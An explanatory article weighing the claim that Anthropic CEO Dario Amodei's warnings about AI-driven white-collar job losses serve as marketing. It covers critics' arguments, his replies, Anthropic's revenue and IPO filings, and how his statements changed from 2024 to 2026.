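# Are Dario Amodei's job-loss warnings a sales pitch? The criticism, his replies and the evidence

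## The 2025 warning, the accusation and Amodei's replies

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company that he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that individuals use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software and office work. Most of its income comes from businesses and other organisations rather than individual subscribers. Since May 2025, Amodei has warned publicly that AI could put a large share of junior office workers out of a job within a few years. Several journalists and commentators have replied that he gains from saying so because his company sells AI. He has rejected the accusation, most directly in June 2026.

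### What Amodei told Axios

The warning that started the argument appeared on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. Amodei told them that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions, and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He was describing a possibility, and his ranges were wide. US unemployment was a little above 4% at the time, so the rate would rise to between more than twice and nearly five times that level, at some point from mid-2026 to mid-2030. The phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which has been associated with Amodei ever since, came from the Axios headline.

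He based his warning on a shift he expected in how companies use AI. In 2025 they used it mainly for augmentation, where AI helps a worker do a task. He expected them to move towards automation, where AI does the task instead, in "as little as a couple of years or less". VandeHei and Allen outlined how jobs would then be lost. Employers would stop opening new positions, stop refilling vacant ones, and finally replace staff with agents, AI systems that carry out whole pieces of work on their own.

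Axios noted the irony that Amodei gave the interview after a day onstage promoting what his technology could do in coding and in other products that replace human work. The column ran the week after Anthropic released Claude 4. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction but argued that AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and that workers are "already a little bit better off" if the warning reaches them.

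He also proposed remedies, which he later cited in his defense against critics. The most concrete was a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue an AI company earns each time someone uses its model would go to the government for redistribution. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. The proposal is some evidence of good faith, but a tax on every AI company would cost Anthropic money without putting it at a disadvantage to rivals, and suggesting it in an interview committed him to nothing. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, raising even $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion of AI revenue, so the proposal also implied an industry large enough to appeal to investors.

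### Three accusations

Critics who call the warnings self-serving make different accusations against Amodei. They disagree, often without noticing, about who his intended audience is.

According to the sales-pitch charge, Amodei is talking to employers with large payrolls, who hear that Claude can do the work of junior staff and see what they could save. According to the investor-hype charge, he is talking to potential AI investors, who hear that the technology is immensely powerful and value Anthropic accordingly. The exclusion charge is that he is talking to governments, hoping they will keep other companies from building advanced AI.

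Amodei was already being accused of hype in May 2025, when he told Axios that critics say "You're just hyping it up." The fullest versions of the accusation came in autumn 2026 and concerned warnings of human extinction, with job losses a minor theme at most. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work "demands unprecedented investment". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, claimed more mildly that such warnings "can double as" a pitch for the technology's power. In October 2026 the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's planned first sale of shares to the public, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. The word "alarmist" criticises Amodei's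 tone, however, and does not by itself accuse him of a financial motive.

Arguments about extinction warnings apply only partly to job warnings. A technology that might end the world sounds powerful, but nobody buys it for that purpose. Companies do pay for software that replaces an analyst's work, so the job warning is more plausible as an advertisement than the extinction warning.

### The salesman argument

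Two days after the Axios column, CNN's Allison Morrow made the most direct accusation that Amodei's warnings were a sales pitch. Her article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller*, also called him a salesman in its headline. Morrow noted that Amodei had cited no research for the 50% figure, stood to profit from the technology he was warning about, and had an interest in making his product look inevitable and frighteningly powerful. She concluded that his warnings "feel more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement).

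Morrow opened by imagining the head of a soda company who announces that soda-making technology will soon ruin the global economy. Listeners would think him a liar or a crank, she wrote, yet they take the same statement seriously from a technology executive. The comparison leaves out what makes the sales-pitch charge plausible. Employers buy office automation and their workers would lose the jobs, so an employer can hear the warning as an offer. Morrow did not make this argument. She wrote about attention for Anthropic and never said which customers the "ad" was for. VandeHei and Allen provided better support for it in Axios, where they reported that they had talked to scores of chief executives and that every one was trying to work out when AI could displace workers at scale. There was therefore an audience for such an offer, whether or not Amodei was addressing it.

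Part of Morrow's case is out of date, because models have plainly passed the limits she described. She said that Claude and ChatGPT were good at a few specific things, such as summarising documents and writing emails, but "hit their limits fast", so an economic revolution seemed far off. A year later, in the Bloomberg Originals documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, released on 10 June 2026, Boris Cherny, the engineer behind the coding product Claude Code, said that Claude was writing almost all of the code at Anthropic and had written all of his own for at least six months. Her complaint that models make things up has held up better, since Anthropic conceded in the same documentary that they sometimes invent an answer. Her objection to the 50% figure doesn't depend on how good the models are, because Amodei gave the number without showing where it came from.

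Morrow also asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner about a scenario Amodei had sketched for Axios, in which the economy grows 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. Sojourner replied that this would take a jump of about 30% in labour productivity. If unemployment rises from 4% to 20%, the number of people in work falls from 96 to 80 per 100 people in the labour force. For output to grow by 10%, each worker must then produce 1.10 × 96/80, or 1.32 times as much as before, which is close to his estimate. Sojourner called the vision "wildly unprecedented" and pointed out that productivity grew just 2–3% when computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s.

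Mark Cuban, the technology entrepreneur, also objected on economic grounds, in a post that Morrow quoted. He wrote that America once had more than two million secretaries, as well as separate employees who took dictation. Technology displaced them, and he expected AI to bring new companies and raise total employment. His argument does not depend on Amodei's motives, and he said nothing about them, though people sometimes cite him among those who call the warning a sales pitch.

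Romero (2025) makes a moral complaint, although its title, *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, continues "for the People Selling the Predictions", which sounds like Morrow's charge. When people tell Alberto Romero that the thing they are "building and selling" will take his job, he answers, "Then stop." He argues that if they believe what they say, they owe the public more than a warning and should avoid the damage or at least compensate for it. This argument is strongest if Amodei is sincere. Amodei had answered both demands in Axios. He said that nobody can step in front of the train, only steer it, and for compensation he suggested a token tax of 3% of revenue. He offered no calculation to show whether that would compensate half of a generation's entry-level office workers.

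### Jensen Huang and the exclusion charge

At the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, a reporter asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the forecast. Huang answered that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, reported the three beliefs that Huang then attributed to Amodei: that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", that it is so expensive that nobody else should, and that it is mighty enough to put everybody out of work, "which explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang often appears on lists of people who dismissed the warnings as marketing, and The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) names him as one of them, but his 2025 charge was that Amodei thinks only one company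 should build AI.

In Huang's account, the job warning is a premise in an argument for keeping others out. He did not mention corporate buyers, payrolls or Claude's sales. He argued separately that some jobs would disappear, many would appear, and companies hire more people whenever they become more productive.

In response to Huang, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI" and had advocated a national transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic. The spokesperson added that Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs, but did not address whether those concerns help the company sell its products, because Huang had not raised the matter.

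The same goes for Amodei's angriest and most quoted reply. On 30 July 2025, in Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), the host Alex Kantrowitz told Amodei that Huang thinks Amodei wants to control the whole industry because he believes only he can build AI safely. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei said. As evidence, he said Anthropic had been first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties safety measures to how capable its models become, and had encouraged competitors to write their own. He said it had also published its research on the inner workings of models, even where secrecy would have brought a commercial advantage.

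That record is hard to reconcile with a wish to be the only builder, and in the remarks Nolan reported, Huang cited no statement in which Amodei expressed that wish. The record does not rule out a weaker form of the charge. In Lichtenberg (2025), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, an Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that would burden developers who release their models freely. A company could want such rules and still accept several large rivals.

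Huang's later remarks do not give a single explanation of Amodei's motives. In March 2026, answering a question about Anthropic, he called the desire to warn people "really terrific" and added that "scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). That spring he told an interviewer that talk of AI eliminating 50% of entry-level jobs was "ridiculous" and that some chief executives, whom he did not name, develop a "God complex" and think they know everything. Huang also acknowledged, as Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, that the people giving such warnings are trying to be helpful. He was accusing them of overconfidence rather than salesmanship. He argued that they confuse a job's tasks with its purpose. On this view, a software engineer's task is coding, but the purpose is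 solving problems, and demand for that has no fixed limit.

Huang did allege a sales motive in September 2026, but about fears of AI-enabled hacking, not job losses. He told a Goldman Sachs conference that those fears had spread because the industry was about to launch security products, and asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reported that remark alongside one from July, when Huang called the idea that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". Later in September, he said that people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said in the same answer that he did not know their motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

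Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells more chips as AI grows and when governments restrict it less. Nvidia and Anthropic had also clashed before VivaTech over American limits on chip exports, as Thubron recounts in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and cited cases of people smuggling chips into China in fake pregnant bellies or alongside live lobsters. Nvidia denied the stories. By 2026 Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic, so Huang now gains if Anthropic succeeds.

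### Amodei's answers to the marketing charge

His earliest reply to sceptics who call the warnings hype, in the Axios interview, was to ask, "Well, what if they're right?" He was asking them to stop discussing his motives and consider whether the forecast is correct. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because a correct forecast can also be an advertisement.

On the podcast in July 2025 he came a little closer to answering the charge. He complained that people who run trillion-dollar companies were "imputing all these bizarre motives" to him, and said that speaking up was risky for Anthropic. He said some US officials were upset with the company over its positions on AI regulation and chip exports, and peers attacked him whenever he raised such subjects, including AI's economic effects. These risks seem real, but they concern Anthropic's relations with Washington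 and other AI companies, while the sales-pitch charge concerns its customers. He also said that his critics were far more financially invested in AI's success than he was, and compared Anthropic's value of about $60 billion with the trillions on their side. Less than a year later investors valued the company at $965 billion, so the comparison no longer supports his argument much.

Amodei answered the accusation directly only in the Bloomberg Originals documentary. The interviewer, Emily Chang, first cited Huang's objection that Amodei conflates tasks with jobs, then said that "other folks" call the warnings "doom marketing" that benefits Anthropic. Amodei said he wanted to "push back hard" against this, and that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing". He said that in every interview he discusses ways to address the risks, from taxes and macroeconomic policy to where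 new jobs might come from, and that he had spent about five pages of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* on tasks, jobs and why this time differs from earlier ones. Social media, he said, then cuts all this down to three-second clips.

The News International's version of this answer differs from the transcript of the recording in three places. It has Amodei say that clips make people believe the warnings are a "marketing-based stunt", a phrase that is not in the transcript, and it changes "macroeconomic" policy to "microeconomic". The third change alters his meaning. Amodei said that his message is definitely not "doom is coming", but the newspaper gives his message as "no doom is coming", which makes him rule out catastrophe when he had only declined to predict it. The line about cheap marketing is reliable, because *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Risks Are Still Real*, another press report,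 gives it in the same words.

Proposals to tax AI companies would be unusual in an advertisement, and the Axios column supports Amodei's reply, since it listed remedies that Morrow's attack left out. But Chang had said that the warnings benefit Anthropic, and Amodei denied only that this is their purpose. His retort about "cheap marketing" makes the same accusation against his critics, but doesn't establish whether it is true of either side.

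In a longer cut of the interview, released a week later as Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said he had always maintained that he did not know what would happen and was giving "an order of magnitude". The Axios column supports this only partly, because he said "could" but also said that most workers are "unaware that this is about to happen".

Amodei also said that enterprise customers can either do the same work with fewer people or do more with the people they have, and that Anthropic pushes them towards the second whenever it can. This bears more directly on the sales-pitch charge than anything else he has said. If it is true, the company's salespeople are arguing against the use that the warning is supposed to advertise. He gave no figures for how often customers take the advice, and his description confirms that some of them come to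 Anthropic thinking about cutting their payrolls.

### Motive, effect and truth

The dispute involves three questions that need separate answers: why Amodei gives the warnings, whether they help Anthropic sell, and whether they are correct. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang is "talking his own book", meaning promoting what he has money in, but is also a genuine techno-optimist. Amodei could likewise believe his warnings and win customers by giving them.

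Evidence about Amodei's motive has to come from his conduct: whether he said the same things before Anthropic had much to sell, whether he says them to audiences who will never buy Claude, and whether he keeps saying them when they become inconvenient. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May that he was changing his emphasis, which could reflect new evidence or new incentives. Testimony from insiders helps a little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." But he was describing his colleagues' fears of extinction, not Amodei's views on job losses.

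Amodei's sincerity has no bearing on the commercial effect of his warnings. Measuring that effect would require knowing why companies bought Claude, why investors paid what they did, and whether either group would have acted differently if he had kept quiet. Rising sales after May 2025 are not enough evidence on their own, because Anthropic's revenue was already growing about tenfold a year before he spoke to Axios.

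Amodei's interests affect how far anyone should trust his forecast, but whether it is true depends on what happens to employment. In May 2025 the public had mostly his word to go on, since he cited no research for the figure of one half, and Morrow was right to give that word less weight because of his stake. But discounting his word does not provide evidence that the forecast is wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics was explaining why the losses had not yet shown up (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). The period Amodei gave runs until May 2030.

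## Evidence from Anthropic's business

### Who pays for Claude

The sales-pitch charge works only if employers of office workers buy Claude, and they do. Companies and other organisations supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, according to *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the financial data firm PitchBook. More than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year, about twice as many as two months earlier.

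Anthropic disclosed more on 26 October 2026, when it published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The research firm Sacra's profile of the company, *Anthropic*, draws on that filing and a 2 November amendment. It groups customers by spending rather than by whether they are businesses. In the year to 30 September, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Few individuals spend $100,000 a year on AI, and some of the smaller customers are businesses, so these figures are consistent with PitchBook's 80%.

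Rolfes puts Anthropic's annual run-rate (current revenue projected over a year) at $1 billion in late 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. Because the run-rate was so small in late 2024, an enterprise share of 80% in June 2026 means that organisations supplied most of the growth.

Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%. Usage customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A million tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20. An agent working through a long task uses many tokens, so Anthropic earns more when a customer gives Claude more work, even without new users.

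Anthropic does not need its customers to cut jobs, though. A law firm that keeps all its juniors and takes on twice as many cases may buy more tokens than one that halves its junior staff and takes on no new cases. Amodei's claim that Anthropic steers customers towards doing more with the people they have is therefore believable, and that advice can earn the company just as much as advising job cuts would.

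### Comparing Claude with a salary

Critics think Amodei's warning changes what buyers compare Claude with. If Claude cost a company $10,000 a year for each analyst who used it, it would be expensive compared with other office software, which might cost a few hundred dollars, but cheap compared with a junior analyst's $60,000 salary. A buyer who believes Claude can do the analyst's job will compare its price with the salary, and Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of such jobs encourages that belief.

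The forecast may also make employers buy AI sooner. David Stout, who runs the AI company webAI, named Amodei among the executives whose urgent tone implies that disruption is inevitable (Stout, 2026, *The billion-dollar justification*). An employer who believes that has reason to worry that competitors will cut costs first.

The weakness of this account is that buyers also compare Claude with other AI models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies balking at their bills in June, including one that, according to a consultant, had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". A salary limits what an employer will pay for AI, but competition among AI companies can push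 the price far below that limit. Anthropic has cut its own prices, and Sacra reports that the company estimated the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Amodei's warning was also about AI in general, so it promoted his competitors' products as well as his own. An employer whom the 2025 warning persuaded to buy AI could easily have bought it from OpenAI, which had more business customers than Anthropic until April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Axios cited.

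### The argument that fear sells

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson makes a broader version of the charge, one that does not depend on salaries. She called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and wrote that it had "worked brilliantly" for the AI industry (Olson, 2026, *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*). Her evidence is a series of warnings. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of existential risk, and by 2026 he and his peers were talking about lost jobs and cyberattacks instead. In The Straits Times version of the column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026), she cited Amodei's job forecast, which he had repeated that January. She also cited Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, a model that finds unknown security flaws in software, to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon.

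These examples show that AI executives often talk about danger and that the danger they describe changes, but not that any company bought more AI as a result. Olson also called Anthropic's evidence about Mythos "unsettling", and the danger seems to have been real, so Mythos is a poor example of hype.

The argument is older than the dispute over Amodei. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". It also recalls Joseph Bernstein's similar argument that alarm over online disinformation "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because a platform that can swing an election can presumably sell an advertiser's products. Much of that alarm came from Facebook's critics, who had no wish to help it sell advertising, so a frightening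 claim can help a company whatever the speaker intends.

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that extinction warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He jokes that AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that fear is the industry's best pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so AI companies' advertisements seem to promise help. But television commercials are mostly aimed at households, and a finance director may welcome a message that would put off a family.

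Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, thinks the doom talk was bad for business. On his podcast in May 2026, he said it came from Silicon Valley communities that had long worried about catastrophic AI, and argued that executives were abandoning it because of planned share sales, public opinion and more sceptical journalism (Newport, 2026, *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*). If he is right that planned share sales make executives sound less alarming, they must expect alarm to put investors off, while the investor-hype charge assumes that it attracts them.

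### Warnings or better models

To find out whether the warnings increase sales of Claude, a researcher would have to compare companies whose managers had heard them with similar companies whose managers had not. An experiment could show the forecast to some purchasing managers, then ask all of them what they would pay for Claude. Revenue figures can't replace such a test, because Anthropic's models improved greatly while Amodei was giving his warnings, and either could have brought in customers.

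Some details in the accounts suggest that Anthropic's sales grew because of its models rather than Amodei's warnings. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same months in 2025. If the two measures are comparable, around two thirds of the 2026 revenue came from organisations and people who were already paying for Claude. They knew from experience what it could do and would have learned little from a forecast in the press. Such a forecast might still have helped to attract them in the first place, or persuaded their directors to approve a larger budget.

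Growth also slowed when the models disappointed users. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. He wrote that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Amodei had also softened his language about jobs in May 2026, just before growth slowed, and a defender of the sales-pitch charge could cite this as the cause. But most of the revenue comes from usage charges, and it is hard to see why programmers would give Claude less work within weeks because Amodei sounded more cheerful.

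### Political costs

The warnings may help Anthropic sell, but they may also harm it. An S-1 has to tell investors what could harm the company, in passages called risk factors. Anthropic wrote there that "statements by our executives" had drawn attacks from powerful politicians and might draw more, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It added that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences it listed included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also counts Amodei's reputation among the risks.

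These passages are weak evidence of Amodei's motive, though a defender could cite them as proof that he speaks out despite the harm to his company. Investors can sue a company that hides a danger from them, so its lawyers list every harm they can think of, and Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic would need the same warning about political backlash whether Amodei was sincere or exaggerating for profit.

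The political conflict that has most visibly hurt Anthropic also began over an issue other than jobs, the military's use of its models. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, but it is weak evidence about why Amodei talks about unemployment.

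Some people who want the AI industry to prosper have complained that Amodei's warnings damage it. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that the warnings had helped drive a public backlash against AI. Baker wrote that Amodei was about to lead one of the world's most important companies and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) reports the exchange.

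Amodei replied that his messages had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he wrote because he thought the industry was not describing an inspiring enough future. He agreed that AI's unpopularity was "a big problem" but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people always suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

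Neither man offered a measurement. Amodei's explanation is also compatible with Baker's, because people who already distrust technology companies may distrust them more after hearing one of their leaders predict mass unemployment. Baker's complaint still counts against the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, since he wants AI companies to do well and thinks the warnings hurt them. But the charge and the complaint could both be true if the warnings attract employers and repel everyone else.

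In a letter of 5 October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction, and said Amodei's instinct was to "wreak havoc on the public SI discourse" (Stan). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Moreno saw the extinction warnings as a reason not to buy the shares.

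### The token tax

Amodei's best evidence of good faith in 2025 was the token tax, which he said was against his economic interest. Based on Anthropic's accounts, a 3% tax would have taken about $1 billion of the company's $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter alone, it would have taken about $510 million, nearly doubling Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million.

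That assumes Anthropic would pay the tax itself. If every AI company had to pay, each could pass most of the tax on to its customers, raising a $100 bill to about $103. If the critics are right that employers compare the price of Claude with a salary, employers would hardly notice the increase, and the tax would cost Anthropic less.

Anthropic has the means to campaign for the tax. According to Stanciuc, it told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. The passages that Politico and Axios quoted from this part of the filing concern regulation and safety, not taxation. If Anthropic lobbied for the tax with a draft law and a budget, that would be real evidence that Amodei was willing to act against his company's interest.

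### The share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share for an offering of 980 million shares, nearly all of them newly issued (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shares closed the first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

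If Anthropic believed fear raised its value, its IPO was the time to use it. The company told investors in the S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. In a video for investors, Amodei said "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*).

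This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic frightens investors into paying more, but not against the simpler idea that it impresses them with the power of its technology. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in the S-1 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic could make that enormous claim about what the technology can do without mentioning lost jobs to investors.

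Days before the listing, Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave an hour-long interview to Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He went much further than Amodei, saying he thought it very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". People would move briefly to new occupations, then depend on the state with no hope of working again. In *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”* (2026), Futurism's correspondent Joe Wilkins extended the investor-hype criticism to Lin. He argued that Lin had a vested interest in "juicing his company's flagship product with tales of dread", since Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and investors pay more for a company whose AI seems more powerful. Wilkins also wrote that Lin expected people to become unemployable within months, but in the quoted remarks, Lin said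 only that AI would surpass people "very soon".

Lin probably stood to gain from a high share price, although Anthropic's filings do not show how many shares he holds. The same was true of every colleague with shares, including any who praised Claude or said nothing that week, so his shares do not show whether he meant what he said. An interview with a safety nonprofit was also an odd way to reach the people buying $81 billion of stock. They could read the company's accounts, and its revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year.

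## Evidence from Amodei's statements over time and to different audiences

### What each explanation predicts

Amodei's own statements are a better guide to his motive than Anthropic's accounts. If he warns about jobs mainly to sell Claude, he should have started once Claude was on sale, and he should sound most alarming to potential customers. Concern about jobs from before he had a product, and a similar message to bankers and journalists, would suggest that he believes what he says.

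Some of Amodei's behaviour fits both a sales pitch and sincere concern. A better model is easier to sell and also threatens more jobs, so both would lead him to sound more alarmed as Claude improved. Both would also lead him to praise the technology, since a forecast of job losses assumes that AI can do the work. Sincere people also adjust their tone to their listeners, and someone who has held a belief for years can later use it to sell things.

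### Before Anthropic had much to sell

The earliest evidence about jobs comes from a Wall Street Journal profile of Amodei and his sister, published on 20 November 2026. Amodei had suggested that immersive video games might ease what the profile called "political strife caused by AI-induced joblessness" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei Once Suggested Immersive Video Games Could Calm AI Job-Loss Unrest*). Jornal 24 Horas (2026), in *CEO da Anthropic teria sugerido usar games para acalmar 'desempregados pela IA'*, reports that the Journal found the suggestion in messages he exchanged with colleagues on Slack while he worked at OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. The Journal did not explain how the games would help or describe the idea as an official proposal.

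The remark embarrassed Amodei. *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used* (Wilkins, 2026) presented it as a scheme to pacify angry masses, though the Journal wrote "immersive", not "hyper-addictive". But the remark supports him on the question of motive, because he was discussing mass joblessness privately with colleagues more than four years before the 2025 warning, before Anthropic existed. It doesn't show how likely he thought such joblessness was, or how soon he expected it. He may have been half joking, although Wilkins reports that he defended the idea in rigorous debates.

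Amodei also took AI's power seriously when it was bad for business. Before OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology publication The Information. The team was worried about safety rather than jobs, but Amodei's job forecast rests on the same belief about what AI will be able to do.

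When Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, Anthropic was already selling Claude, though its annualised revenue was still only about $1 billion. He discussed work near the end of the long essay on AI's benefits and was fairly optimistic about the short term. As long as AI was better at only 90% of a job, he wrote, people would concentrate on the other 10%, become more productive and earn more, and that 10% would expand "to continue to employ almost everyone". In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that people could no longer rely on this, and society would have to reorganise its economy. He thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would probably be only a small part of the answer.

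Seven months later he told Axios that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. His long-run worry had barely changed. In the essay he feared that "most or all humans may not be able to contribute meaningfully" to the economy, and he told Axios it could become hard for "a substantial part of the population to really contribute". His timetable, however, had shortened just as Anthropic's business was taking off, and a critic can fairly point to that. But Claude had also improved, and Axios described the newest version as able to code at near-human levels, so a sincere forecaster might have shortened the timetable too.

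### One day in May 2025

Amodei gave that interview after his day onstage at Anthropic's developer event, which was an obvious place to talk about job losses if they were his best sales argument. But Axios didn't quote anything he said onstage, and the columnists themselves described Claude's uses as "human-replacing".

Developers are also a poor audience for the test. They build software with Claude, but few control a payroll, and many hold the kind of job Amodei was worried about. Chief executives, who control payrolls, were more likely to read Axios than to attend the event. The difference between what he said on stage and what he said in the interview is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

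### The argument of January 2026

On the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025, Amodei described AI replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts, as Lichtenberg recounts. He made the full argument two months later in an essay that Axios covered on 26 January 2026.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei first used farming to explain how labour markets usually absorb new machines. When machines do 90% of the work, farmers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so each produces ten times as much and wages rise. Eventually machines do nearly everything and farm employment collapses, but people move to factories and later to offices. He accepted that AI might follow the same course but wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

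He gave four reasons. First, AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, so people have less time to adjust. Second, it covers many kinds of mental work at once. A graduate who cannot find a junior job in law cannot simply switch to finance or consulting if AI is disrupting those too, and AI will be good at many of the new jobs that appear. He therefore called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Third, AI seems to overtake less able workers first, and retraining does little to change ability, so he feared that these workers could become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass". Fourth, AI companies often take only months to find and train away the weaknesses in their models that would otherwise leave people the last 10% of a job.

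In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz judged Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". That is true of Amodei's general outlook, but he had become more pessimistic about jobs. In 2024 he expected people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time, but in 2026 he doubted that this would delay job losses for long. He also relied in 2024 on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. By 2026 he argued that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile.

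Amodei agreed in the essay that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, which a company advertising software that replaces workers has little reason to admit. Other parts of the essay could serve as advertising. To show that a human touch might not protect many jobs, he wrote that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's diagnosis and bedside manner better than those of her care providers. He also imagined AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. He meant this as a warning about concentrated wealth, but an investor could read it as a forecast of returns.

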